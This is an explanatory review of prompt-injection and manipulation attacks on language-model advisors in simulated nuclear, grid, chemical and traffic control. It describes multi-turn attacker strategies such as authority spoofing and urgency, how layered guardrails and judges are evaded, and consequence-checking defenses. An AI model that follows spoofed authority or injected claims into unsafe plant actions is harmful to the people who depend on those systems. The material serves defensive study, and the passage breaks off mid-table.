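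*Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* (2025) simulated attackers who switch large electrical loads to disturb a power grid's frequency. In one scenario, emergency load shedding allowed the generators' automatic response to stabilize the system. In other runs with network delay or lost packets, load shedding reacted too late to prevent instability. Rejecting the late commands or keeping the existing settings would not have saved the grid either. Protection that has to act this quickly should run on local measurements, with no language model or remote approval in its path.

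## Sustained attacks on a simulated nuclear control room

In NRT-Bench, a simulated nuclear control room that Lee and colleagues published in June 2026, an attacker can send up to ten messages in a session and adapt each one to the effects of the last. An attacker who could send only one false message would have to guess how the advisor would react. The target is a team of language models that check one another's decisions.

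### The plant and its operators

The plant is a simplified pressurized-water reactor. Water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water that drives a turbine. The simulator tracks 14 quantities, such as the coolant pressure (15.5 megapascals at the start), and updates them by fixed rules at every clock tick. Each alarm depends on a single threshold, such as the pressure falling below 15.1 megapascals.

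At every tick, the simulator also computes the status of the six critical safety functions: control of the nuclear reaction, removal of heat from the core, a working heat sink, an intact coolant system, an intact containment building and control of radioactivity. Each function is intact, degraded or lost, and the first loss ends the session as a successful attack. Many other benchmarks for attacks on language models instead use another model to judge whether a reply was harmful.

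A senior reactor operator has final command of the team. A reactor operator runs the reactor side, a turbine operator runs the steam side, and a field operator may take only low-impact actions. A safety advisor reviews the other four agents' decisions. In each run, the same language model plays all five roles.

An attacker might pose as the plant manager and ask for a change to a cooling system. The operators read the message, discuss it on their internal message system, and may propose an action. A minor adjustment to a safety subsystem has authority level 2 in normal operation, level 3 in abnormal conditions and level 4 in an emergency. High-level actions go to the mock human approver, which follows fixed rules and so cannot become suspicious as a person might.

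The attacker then learns whether any check blocked the message, which agents reacted, and what they wrote, in excerpts of up to 80 characters. It also sees the plant's general condition, the number of active alarms and whether any safety function changed. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plays the attacker and uses this summary to write the next message. It follows four broad strategies:

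- Authority spoofing, in which it poses as a manager, regulator or vendor.
- Urgency, in which it uses time pressure to get the team to skip its checks.
- Gradual escalation, in which it builds trust before making the harmful request.
- Prompt extraction, in which it tries to obtain the operators' hidden instructions and use them.

### Fresh attacks on two models

The first experiment compared GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model from March 2026, with Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model from October 2025. Lee and colleagues varied the plant's starting condition, the optional guardrails and the presence of the safety advisor, producing eight conditions. They ran 72 sessions per model in each condition, though simulator errors spoiled a few. The table shows the attack success rate, the share of sessions in which the plant lost a safety function.

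| Plant | Guardrails | Safety advisor | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Steady | Off | Off | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| Steady | Off | On | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Steady | On | Off | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Steady | On | On | 1.4% | 43.1% |
| Coolant leak | Off | Off | 23.6% | 40.8% |
| Coolant leak | Off | On | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | On | Off | 29.2% | 44.4% |
| Coolant leak | On | On | 29.2% | 33.3% |
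| All sessions | | | 23.7% | 37.5% |

The overall gap is too large to be sampling error, since the 95% intervals are 20–27% for GPT-5.4 mini and 34–41% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But the attacker wrote new messages for each model, so Claude may have faced somewhat better attacks.

Authority spoofing was the most effective strategy, succeeding in 37.8% of sessions against GPT and 54.2% against Claude. Gradual escalation succeeded in 29.2% and 50.3%, and urgency in 18.9% and 34.5%. Prompt extraction succeeded in only about 10% of sessions against either model. The models differed most when the attacker impersonated the plant manager to obtain a high-level action (24.2% for GPT, 50.0% for Claude). Human teams have a related weakness. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *TEAM-SimHRA*, a simulation of control-room teams with no attacker, list suppressed dissent and errors that spread through authority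 among the causes of team failure.

The mock approver provided little protection. When the attacker specifically aimed to get an action past it, the plant lost a safety function in 37.5% of sessions with GPT and 49.2% with Claude.

In half of the conditions, a small coolant leak starts 30 ticks into the run. The plant is soon in an emergency, and the team has to authorize injecting extra water. The attack success rate for GPT averaged 31% across the four leak conditions, compared with 17% in steady operation. For Claude, the rates were nearly the same, at 38% with a leak and 37% in steady operation.

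The attacker may not have caused all the losses during a leak, because a team can mishandle an accident without being attacked. Lee and colleagues do not report how often the plant lost a safety function without an attack. *Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control* tested language-model agents, without an attacker, on a 26-step procedure for shutting down and restarting a reactor. A single agent completed 66% of the procedure on average, and a team of agents completed 78%. The task is different, but the result makes it unsafe to assume a failure rate near zero without attacks. This uncertainty about the cause of losses is smaller in steady operation, where the simulated plant stays within its normal range unless someone acts on it.

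### Why the same defenses gave 1.4% and 43.1%

Lee and colleagues list ten guardrails, although the tenth is only a setting that turns on the other nine. Those nine check the sender's signature, limit which roles may take which actions, require a second person for serious actions, require a cited procedure, and require disclosure when someone presents a request as urgent. They also limit how often each sender can write, lock the procedure documents, prevent anyone from silencing the most important alarms, and give the safety advisor a veto channel. The simulator bans disabling safety subsystems even when the guardrails are off.

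In steady operation with every defense on, the plant lost a safety function in 1 of 72 sessions with GPT and 31 of 72 with Claude. The attacks in this comparison used the same strategies but different messages, although the paper describes them as identical.

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the guardrails respond to structured output, such as a formal request for an action or a cited procedure, and Claude seems to have put more of its harmful turns in ordinary prose that the software could not classify. Second, in the logs, Claude as safety advisor approved many requests from false authorities of a kind that GPT vetoed in the same role.

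The first explanation is incomplete. Free text does not normally operate plant equipment, so someone must still have taken a harmful action afterwards or failed to take a necessary one, and the paper does not trace which. If free text can change the simulated plant without passing through the classifier, the simulator has a flaw that a real plant could avoid by accepting only structured commands. The second explanation is also incomplete. In the experiment, the safety advisor could report concerns but not veto anything, and the paper does not explain how this setting interacts with the guardrail that provides a veto channel. Lee and colleagues designed two stronger settings, one with a veto that the senior operator can override and one with a binding veto, but report no results for either.

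With GPT, the plant lost a safety function in 13 of 72 sessions with only the safety advisor, 15 with only the guardrails, and 1 with both, a drop that is almost certainly not due to chance. With Claude, the count was 24 with either defense alone and 31 with both. A difference that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if the defenses had no effect. The data therefore show that the combination protected GPT and failed to protect Claude, but they don't show that it made Claude worse.

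The results also depend on the state of the plant. Under a coolant leak, GPT's attack success rate was 29.2% with the full set of defenses, the same as with the guardrails alone. Adding only the safety advisor raised GPT's rate from 23.6% to 40.3% but lowered Claude's from 40.8% to 33.3%. Averaged over all conditions, the safety advisor reduced attack success by about 3 percentage points for both models. The guardrails reduced it by 6.9 points for GPT and raised it by 2.1 points for Claude, though the rise could be due to chance.

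Other experiments support the view that a defense's strength depends on the model and the attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around older open models. One of them, which queries the model on several slightly altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote, lowered attack success on Vicuna-7B from 74% to 65% but had no effect on Llama 2 when given identical inputs. The strongest safeguard, a separate classifier, cut attack success on Vicuna-7B to 3% against one kind of attacker but let through 19% of attacks from another kind with a thirtieth of the budget.

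Safeguards can also work well when a company builds them for its own model. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's safeguards reduced successful hijackings of a web browser run by Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% of attempts to 0.5%.

A safety advisor that runs on the same model as the operators may not provide much independent review. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often agents made the same mistakes in forecasts. If the errors of $N$ agents have an average correlation of $\rho$, the group is worth roughly

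$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. Agents on the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten of them were worth only 1.4 independent ones. At that correlation, the five roles in the control room would be worth about 1.3. Forecasting is very different from running a reactor, so this is only a rough guide. A direct test would give Claude's team a safety advisor that runs on GPT, but NRT-Bench did not mix models within a team.

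### Replaying 149 recorded sessions

In the second experiment, Lee and colleagues sent the same recorded messages, in the same order, to four models. They added Gemma 4 26B from Google and Qwen3.5 35B from Alibaba, both of which have public weights. The number of sessions for each strategy is in parentheses.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3.5 35B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
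| Authority spoofing (31) | 22.6% | 16.1% | 12.9% | 6.5% |
| Gradual escalation (41) | 4.9% | 12.2% | 7.3% | 12.2% |
| Urgency (48) | 8.3% | 4.2% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Prompt extraction (29) | 13.8% | 3.4% | 10.3% | 6.9% |
| All sessions (149) | 11.4% | 8.7% | 12.1% | 11.4% |

The totals correspond to 13 to 18 sessions per model, a range too narrow to rank the models. Lee and colleagues see a distinct profile for each model in the rates by strategy, but the counts behind those rates are even smaller. For example, the gap between GPT and Qwen on authority spoofing is the difference between 7 sessions and 2.

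Claude had the higher rate in the first experiment and the lowest in this one. That doesn't mean that Claude became safer, because the two experiments measure different things. In the replay, the attacker cannot react. A message written to exploit one team's reply may make no sense after a different reply, and this should matter most for gradual escalation. Against GPT, gradual escalation fell from 29.2% to 4.9%, much more steeply than authority spoofing, which fell from 37.8% to 22.6%. (Against Claude, the two fell by similar proportions.)

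The selection of sessions also lowered the rates. Lee and colleagues kept only recordings with at least three attacker messages, yet they report that almost all losses occur within the first three turns. A session ends when the plant loses a safety function, so this rule discarded every attack that succeeded on the first or second message. The replay also contains no sessions from the condition in which GPT scored 1.4% and Claude 43.1%.

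Replay gives every model the same messages, which the first experiment did not. Attempts to hide alarms about coolant pressure rarely succeeded in the first experiment, and Lee and colleagues attribute this to a hard-coded lock that acts before any language model sees the request. But in the replay, the same goal succeeded in 7 of 18 sessions against Gemma, so a lock that does not depend on the model cannot fully explain the earlier low rates.

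### Would a panel of different models be safer?

In the replay, 50 sessions defeated at least one of the four models, but none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' weaknesses barely overlap. They propose a panel in which an action goes ahead only if every model allows it. They calculate that this panel would have stopped all 50 attacks, though they call this an upper bound.

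If each model fails about a tenth of the time and their weaknesses are unrelated, a session that defeats all four should be extremely rare. The next table compares the replay results with those expected if each model kept its own failure rate and failed independently of the others. The observed counts for two and three models follow from the totals in the paper.

| Models defeated in a session | Sessions observed | Sessions expected by chance |
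|---|---:|---:|
| None | 99 | 94 |
| One | 37 | 46 |
| Two | 11 | 8 |
| Three | 2 | 0.7 |
| Four | 0 | 0.02 |

The failures overlap slightly more than chance predicts, so the zero in the last row is not evidence that the models complement one another. On these assumptions, all four models would fail in the same session about once in 7,300 sessions.

Independent failures would still make a panel very effective. But Lee and colleagues ran each session only once per model, so the replay cannot show whether such failures come from differences between the models or from randomness in each run. If one model failed at random in a tenth of sessions, four runs of that model would produce much the same table, and a panel of four copies would work just as well. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any claim about models failing together depends on the chosen baseline for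 independence and on how hard the test items are. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a stricter baseline for their safeguards, the agreement between two runs of the same attack on the same unprotected model. They could not distinguish any of their 21 pairs of safeguards from that baseline.

Models' vulnerabilities overlap much more when attackers search for broadly effective messages. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, with attacks succeeding in 0.5% of attempts. The researchers then tried 44 attacks that had worked on Opus against every other model, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. Adding one of those models as a second approver would therefore have stopped only 19–56% of these attacks.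 None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus.

An attacker facing a panel would therefore do best to start with its most resistant member. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks often failed when repeated on the same model, so some of the apparent differences between models are due to chance. The competition covered single messages and office or coding tasks, so it does not show how often a ten-turn attack on a control room would transfer between models.

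*Manifold of Failure* (2026) also found substantial overlap among five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. For any two of them, 48–69% of the kinds of prompt that broke at least one model broke both. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), researchers trained a language model to attack one target, and its attacks also worked on newer models it had not been trained against. An attacker may therefore not need to develop a separate attack for each member of a panel.

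Models from different companies also make similar mistakes when nobody attacks them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of generated software in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as expected if their errors were independent. The gain depended mostly on which models were combined. A mixed panel is probably safer than a single model, but the evidence doesn't support expecting attacks on it to have a success rate close to zero.

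Requiring every member to agree also makes it easier to block a necessary action. During a coolant leak, an attacker who wants to stop the injection of water needs to persuade only one of the four models to refuse. The proposed panel would not prevent the loss of a safety function through inaction, which may have occurred in some of the 50 sessions. Lee and colleagues do not report how many useful actions the guardrails blocked, so the retained benefit is unknown for the existing defenses as well. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, all seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% predicted from measurements of each safeguard alone.

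### Does a longer attack work better?

Lee and colleagues designed NRT-Bench around sustained pressure. The simulator can also run single-message attacks, but the paper reports no results for them, so readers can't tell how much the extra turns add. Almost all losses occur within three turns, so few of the successful attacks can have been long.

Earlier studies of chat models disagree about how much persistence helps an attacker. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one, and attributes the difference to gradual steering. *PsychJail* (2026) trained an attacker to persuade four models over up to five turns, but the typical success came on the first turn. Because that attacker earned a larger reward for early success, the results may understate the benefit of more turns. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that an attacker with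 more turns may succeed more often because of better messages, better decisions about when to change direction, or simply more attempts.

Attacks can succeed much more often when the attacker can retry. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, they still succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would reach 86% after ten attempts, so some situations must be much harder to exploit than others. A plant operator should therefore limit how often an outside sender can try again, as one of the guardrails in NRT-Bench does.

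An attack can also last longer than a conversation. According to Edaily's *AI 해킹 막을 모델 없다…잘못된 정보 심자 91.2%가 공격자 뜻대로* (2026), South Korea's AI Safety Institute planted false information in the long-term memory of agents built on seven models, and the attacks produced the intended result 91.2% of the time on average. An advisor that keeps notes between shifts could be vulnerable to the same attack, and limiting each session to ten turns would not stop it.

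### Newer models and a more realistic plant

No one appears to have published a replication of NRT-Bench or a test of newer models on it. Lee and colleagues promise to release the simulator and the attacks, but in late July 2026 the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, did not link to a dataset.

All four models in the study are small or mid-sized, and newer models resist some attacks better. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests of the GPT-5.6 family, instructions hidden in emails, web pages and files succeeded about 3–4% of the time. The Decoder reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

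Scores like these are a poor guide to behaviour in a control room. Claude Haiku 4.5 also took part in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, where only 1.3% of attempts against it succeeded. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 12% of the time, but the attacker in the first NRT-Bench experiment succeeded in 37.5% of sessions, usually within three messages. Part of the gap is probably because many harmful requests in a control room look like normal work. Some of it could also come from accidents that the team would have mishandled without an attack.

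The simulator is too simple to be used to estimate how often an attack would damage a real reactor, because it has no detailed physics and its alarms depend on one reading at a time. Lee and colleagues ran only two of its four starting scenarios, leaving out a loss of electrical power and a ruptured steam-generator tube. They also ran every model with a single random seed and recommend repeating the most extreme results, particularly the 1.4% and 43.1%, before anyone relies on them.

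## Screening text and checking physical consequences

A defense can examine the text that goes into the advisor or the action that comes out. Screening software estimates whether a message is malicious and tries to block it before it affects the advisor. A consequence check predicts what a proposed action would do to the plant, whatever the advisor's reason for proposing it. This check does not depend on how a particular model phrases its output, unlike some of the guardrails in the nuclear simulation.

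The table compares the two for the chemical tank, which must stay below 90 °C.

| Event at the tank | Screening | Consequence check |
|---|---|---|
| A typical injected instruction leads to too little cooling | Usually stops it | Stops it |
| The same instruction arrives in unusual wording | May miss it | Stops it |
| A note falsely claims that the thermometer reads 6 °C too high | Probably misses it | Stops an unsafe cut in cooling, if it uses the uncorrected reading |
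| The advisor makes a mistake in its arithmetic | Cannot detect it | Stops the action if it is unsafe |
| A contractor sends a true warning in suspicious wording | May wrongly remove it | Lets the extra cooling through |
| An injected instruction wastes coolant but breaks no limit | May stop it | Lets it through |
| Injected text makes the advisor propose nothing | May stop it | Has nothing to check |
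| The thermometer itself sends a false value | Misses it | Misses it |

Even with a good consequence check, screening is useful because it can keep the advisor productive. In Özgüler's maintenance tests, misleading notes caused no harmful activations but kept Qwen from completing any tasks. A filter that removed those notes would have restored the lost work, provided it kept the honest notes.

A consequence check also needs a model of what the action will do. Engineers have such models for tanks and power grids. A model for a text advisory to drivers is much harder to write, because the advisory's effect depends on how people react to it.

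### The layers of Guarded-V2X

*An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) describes Guarded-V2X, a screening system for language models that handle road-traffic text. V2X stands for vehicle-to-everything, the messages between vehicles, roadside units and control centres. The model might summarize hazard notices or help an operator decide which advisory to send. The system does not cover direct control of vehicles or collision avoidance, which have deadlines of milliseconds.

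The threat model assumes that every message has a valid signature. The attacker may be an insider with genuine credentials, or someone whose text reaches the model through a companion app. A message then goes through five layers:

1. A rule filter searches for known injection phrases, requests for unauthorized tools, forbidden encodings and characters that look like ordinary letters but are not. It blocks or passes the message without using a learned model.
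2. A classifier with 110 million parameters gives the message a risk score from 0 to 1. The system blocks any message that scores at or above a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.42.
3. Trusted retrieval restricts the documents that the main language model can look up to a signed collection. Software checks each document's digital fingerprint, so an attacker cannot add a false procedure.
4. The main model, with 13 billion parameters, has to answer in a fixed data format. Software rejects answers that break the format or call for a tool that is not on the permitted list, and it limits how often the model may use its tools.
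5. Several judges, some of them fixed rules and some language models, vote on the answer. They see only the type of action, the risk score and the name of the tool.

Text screening, the first layer, is the easiest to get around. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that an attacker can reword a blocked phrase in endless ways. The post recommends relying more on fixed, non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do. It also passes on the rule that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, an advisor that reads a vendor's note could propose only what the vendor may request.

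The judges in the last layer never see the original message, so an attacker cannot use it to give them instructions, but they also cannot tell whether the facts support the action. A request to publish a lane-closure notice looks the same to them whether or not anything is blocking the lane.

As with a panel of models, adding layers helps most when they fail on different attacks. Dewangan and Msahli estimate the chance of an attack getting past every layer by multiplying the layers' miss rates, and acknowledge that this is optimistic because the failures may be related. Their judges also read the classifier's risk score, so an attack that fools the classifier gives the judges a misleadingly low score.

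### Conflicting results for Guarded-V2X

The data consists of 20,000 simulated messages, half harmless and half attacks. The researchers used 16,000 to train the classifier, 2,000 to tune it and 2,000 to test it. Scripts created the attacks from templates of roadside advisories, operator instructions and maintenance notices, for example by mixing languages or hiding an instruction in a long text. An attack counts as successful if the system accepts an unsafe output, so the tests do not measure effects on traffic.

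The researchers compared the system with an unguarded model, a model prompted to refuse unsafe actions, and a lightweight guardrail that checked the output format and blocked forbidden actions.

| Defense | Attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| None | Single message | 100% |
| Safety prompt | Single message | 96% |
| Lightweight guardrail | Single message | 60% |
| Guarded-V2X, before tuning and without judges | Single message | 57% |
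| None | Two messages | 0.6% |
| Guarded-V2X, all layers | Two messages | 0% |

The 0% in the last row is weak evidence for the system, because the same attacks almost never worked on unguarded models either. The rates correspond to 3 successful attacks in 500 trials without the guardrails and none in 500 with them. A difference of this size would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if the guardrails had no effect. Strangely, six unguarded models, as different as GPT-2 from 2019 and Llama 3 8B, each failed exactly 3 trials.

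Dewangan and Msahli report that the full system kept attack success below 5% for every type of attack. That would be a more useful result, but several of their figures conflict. They credit Meta's PromptGuard with reducing attack success to 8.4% on the two-message test, although the unguarded rate was only 0.6%. On the tuning data, the classifier missed 6.9% of attacks at a threshold of 0.55. The single-message test used a lower threshold of 0.50, which should have caught at least as large a share, yet 57% of the attacks succeeded. The single-message attacks may have been much harder to detect than those in the tuning data, but the design remains more convincing than the reported results until someone resolves these conflicts.

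At the chosen threshold, the classifier flagged 2.7% of harmless messages and missed 2.0% of attacks. On 500 genuine roadside advisories that the researchers altered to create attacks, the figures were 3.1% and 4.2%. When attacks are rare, most flagged messages are harmless at this false-alarm rate. If a control centre received 10,000 messages a day and 10 were attacks, the classifier would flag about 280, of which about 270 would be harmless. An operator who has to review them all may soon stop reading carefully.

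The guardrails took at most 118 milliseconds in 95% of cases, within the study's limit of 150. This excludes the large central models in the robustness tests, which took more than four seconds. The guardrails are therefore fast enough for many advisories, but advice from a slow advisor would still arrive late.

### Wrapping untrusted text in a mock tool call

Another approach leaves the suspicious text in place but labels it as untrusted. Since models are supposed to give tool results the least authority, a developer could present an outside message as the result of a tool call that never happened. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) tested this on seven models, expecting it to make models harder to manipulate.

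As judges, the models marked a maths answer as correct or incorrect, rated an answer from 1 to 10, and chose the better of two answers. The maths task is the closest to a control loop, because a language model used as a gate also answers yes or no. The attacker submits text that contains no solution, and succeeds if the judge marks it as correct.

Another language model wrote the attacks. It proposed a text, received its success rate on 20 questions, and had seven attempts to improve it. The researchers ran 18 of these searches against each version of the prompt and tested the best attack from each search on 60 new questions. They therefore put about the same effort into attacking every version, which they would not have done by reusing attacks written for one version.

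The table gives the average attack success rate in the maths task. In all four versions, the judge's instructions are in the system message.

| Model | Plain | Wrapped | Plain, with warning | Wrapped, with warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
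| Gemma 4 26B | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 52% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

Wrapping the text in a tool result often made the attacks more successful. For GPT-5.4, a warning not to trust the text almost eliminated successful attacks when the text was unwrapped, but had no effect when it was wrapped. Across all three tasks, wrapping increased attack success in 29 of 60 comparisons and reduced it in one, and the other 30 were inconclusive.

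Many of the successful attacks claimed that an earlier check had verified the answer. Gros and Gleave suspect that models believe such claims more readily in a tool result, because tools are usually reliable about facts during training. A model may trust a tool's factual claims more even if it is less likely to follow the tool's instructions. This would be a serious weakness in an advisor, since a false claim about a thermometer can mislead it without containing any instruction.

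Most of the models ran without extended reasoning. When the researchers replayed the maths attacks on GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning turned on, the attacks' success rate against the wrapped version fell from 97% to 27%, and wrapping no longer looked worse than the plain version. They did not search for new attacks against the reasoning model, so it is probably more vulnerable than the replay showed. The tests also covered only judging tasks, and a different style of wrapping might work better.

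### Backup controllers and safety filters

Control engineers faced a similar problem long before language models, because they often had to use software that nobody could fully verify. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe the Simplex architecture, which they designed to let factories upgrade control software while it was running. In their example, a factory never adopted a proven improvement, partly because the last change to its control code had shut the process down.

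In Simplex, a complex controller runs the plant while a monitor watches the plant's state. If the plant is about to leave the region that a simple, trusted controller can handle, the simple controller takes over. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. They invited audience members to put bugs into the control software, and the bugs could not make the system perform worse than before.

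Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains that the monitor only has to determine whether the plant would remain recoverable after a command, not whether the command is correct. On the same principle, the Boeing 777's advanced flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler backup, based on the older 747, can handle. *S3A* (2012) extended Simplex from accidental bugs to malware in the complex controller and added monitoring of the computer itself.

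A safety filter can also modify a command instead of replacing the controller. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe filters that keep the plant safe while changing the command as little as possible. If $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command that the main controller wants and $U_{\text{safe}}(x)$ is the set of commands that are safe in state $x$, the filter applies

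$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \,\in\, U_{\text{safe}}(x)} \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|$$

Suppose the advisor proposes a coolant flow of 40% when the lowest safe flow is 52%. A gate would reject the proposal and keep the current flow, while a filter would set the flow to 52%.

Hobbs and colleagues also describe a rescue by such a system in May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn, and the aircraft went into a dive. The automatic system predicted a collision with the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up. It worked without information about why the pilot had stopped flying, and a consequence check can likewise work without information about why an advisor gave bad advice.

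This independence disappears if the advisor also writes the safety rules. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a driver's instructions into a mathematical description of the safe states, which a fast controller then enforces. This works well for adapting a simulated car to a driver's preferences on slippery roads. But an attacker who could influence the description could widen the set of states that counts as safe, and the controller would enforce the wrong limits. An operator should therefore set the outer limits separately and let the model only tighten them.

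### Predicting the effect on a power grid

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, applies a consequence check to a language-model agent that operates an electricity grid. The attacker controls some of the text that the agent reads but has no direct access to the equipment. Each proposal goes through the same steps:

1. The agent states its proposal as one of four typed commands: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some customers' load, or do nothing. Software checks that the named equipment exists and that the numbers are in range.
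2. A network twin, a computer model of the grid, predicts the flow of power after the action.
3. The gate checks that the grid stays in one piece, that no line or generator exceeds its limit, and that the disconnected load stays within set budgets, with a separate budget for critical customers.
4. If every check passes, the gate releases the command. Otherwise it does nothing, lists the limits that the action would break, and refers the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

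The prediction uses a simplified method called DC power flow. The flow $f_k$ on line $k$ between points $i$ and $j$ is

$$f_k = b_k(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

where $b_k$ measures how easily the line carries power and $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the voltage angles at its ends. The software solves these equations together with the requirement that power in equals power out at every point.

Suppose two identical lines each carry 60 megawatts to a district. Rafy sets most line limits at 1.35 times the normal flow, which gives 81 megawatts here. A tampered work order leads the agent to issue a command to open one of the lines. The command is correctly formed, so it passes a format check. The network twin predicts that the other line would carry 120 megawatts, which is above its limit, so the gate blocks the command.

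The experiment used a standard test grid with 14 connection points, 5 generators and 20 lines. It included 500 trials with an attack and 500 without. The text filter blocked proposals whose prompts contained any of four known attack markers. The table shows how many unsafe actions each defense let through.

| Defense | With an attack | Without an attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 421 | 40 |
| Format check | 421 | 40 |
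| Text filter | 210 | 40 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 | 0 |

The filter stopped none of the 40 unsafe actions in the trials without an attack, because there was no attack text to find. The network twin stopped all 40 because it checks actions the same way whether they come from mistakes or attacks. It also released every safe action and typically took less than half a millisecond.

The proposals in this experiment came from a random source, not a language model. Rafy set the source to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time under attack and 6% of the time otherwise. The 421 therefore reflects this setting and does not measure how often an attack would lead a real model to propose an unsafe action. Similarly, the filter stopped about half of the attacks because two of the four attack styles contained its markers. A better filter or a different mix of attacks would have changed that share.

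A more important limitation of the zero is that Rafy used the same grid model to label actions as unsafe and to determine which ones the gate released. The labels and the releases could therefore conflict only if the software had a bug, so Rafy treats the zero as a test of the software and measures robustness in a separate experiment.

### When the grid model is wrong

In the second experiment, the gate kept its original model while the actual grid differed from it. In one version, the true load at each point was randomly higher or lower than the measured load. In the other, every line could carry less power than the model assumed. The table gives the unsafe-approval rate, the share of truly unsafe actions that the gate approved.

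| Size of the error | Wrong loads | Line limits too high |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in the loads partly cancel because some are too high and others too low, but the errors in the line limits all make the limits too high. If the model allows 81 megawatts on a line that can really carry only 65, the gate will approve an action that puts 75 on it.

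The false-rejection rate, the share of truly safe actions that the gate blocked, stayed at 0% throughout. For the line limits, this was guaranteed because the limit in the model was higher than the true limit, so any flow below the true limit was also below the model's. The gate could still block useful actions in practice.

Operators can reduce the unsafe approvals by leaving a margin. If they suspect that the limits are up to 20% too high, the gate can check flows against 80% of each limit. This would prevent the overloads caused by this error but also block more safe actions. Rafy suggested such margins but did not test them.

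An attacker who knows the limits in the model could do better than a random source by looking for actions that come just below them, where a small error is enough to cause an overload, so 30% is not an upper bound. The DC method also leaves out voltage limits and the rapid changes just after a switch opens, so an action can pass every check and still cause trouble.

### Limits on AI-generated setpoints

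Many plants have no network twin or anything like it, but simple limits on setpoints need no model of the plant. Help Net Security reports the advice of Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS survey report on AI in industrial control. Control systems already check the values that human operators type in, and Hoffman recommends checking values from an AI system in the same way. The additional checks between the AI and the controller are:

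- Reject values outside the limits of the equipment.
- Cap how fast a value can change.
- Raise an alert when a value is outside the normal operating range.
- Require a person to approve changes that affect safety.

These checks address damage from setpoints beyond what the equipment can handle and from changes that are too fast for the process and trigger an emergency shutdown.

The limits are easy to audit, and an attacker cannot change them with persuasive text. But fixed limits do not depend on the plant's state. A coolant flow of 45% may be fine when the tank is at 70 °C and dangerous when it is at 88 °C. A limit that is safe for the hottest conditions would forbid many useful settings at other times. Human approval can compensate for this only if the person sees the temperature along with the request and has time to think about it.

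### Permitted steps that lead to an unsafe state

An advisor can also reach a dangerous state through steps that each pass every check. Suppose the tank is at 83 °C and its temperature stays steady at 60% flow. Each 5 percentage points of flow below 60% warms it by 1 °C every ten minutes. The advisor may change the flow by at most 5 points every ten minutes, and the normal range is 45–75%. A gate predicts the temperature ten minutes ahead and rejects any proposal that would bring the tank to 90 °C.

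| Time | New flow | Temperature ten minutes later | Passes every check? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 0 min | 55% | 84 °C | Yes |
| 10 min | 50% | 86 °C | Yes |
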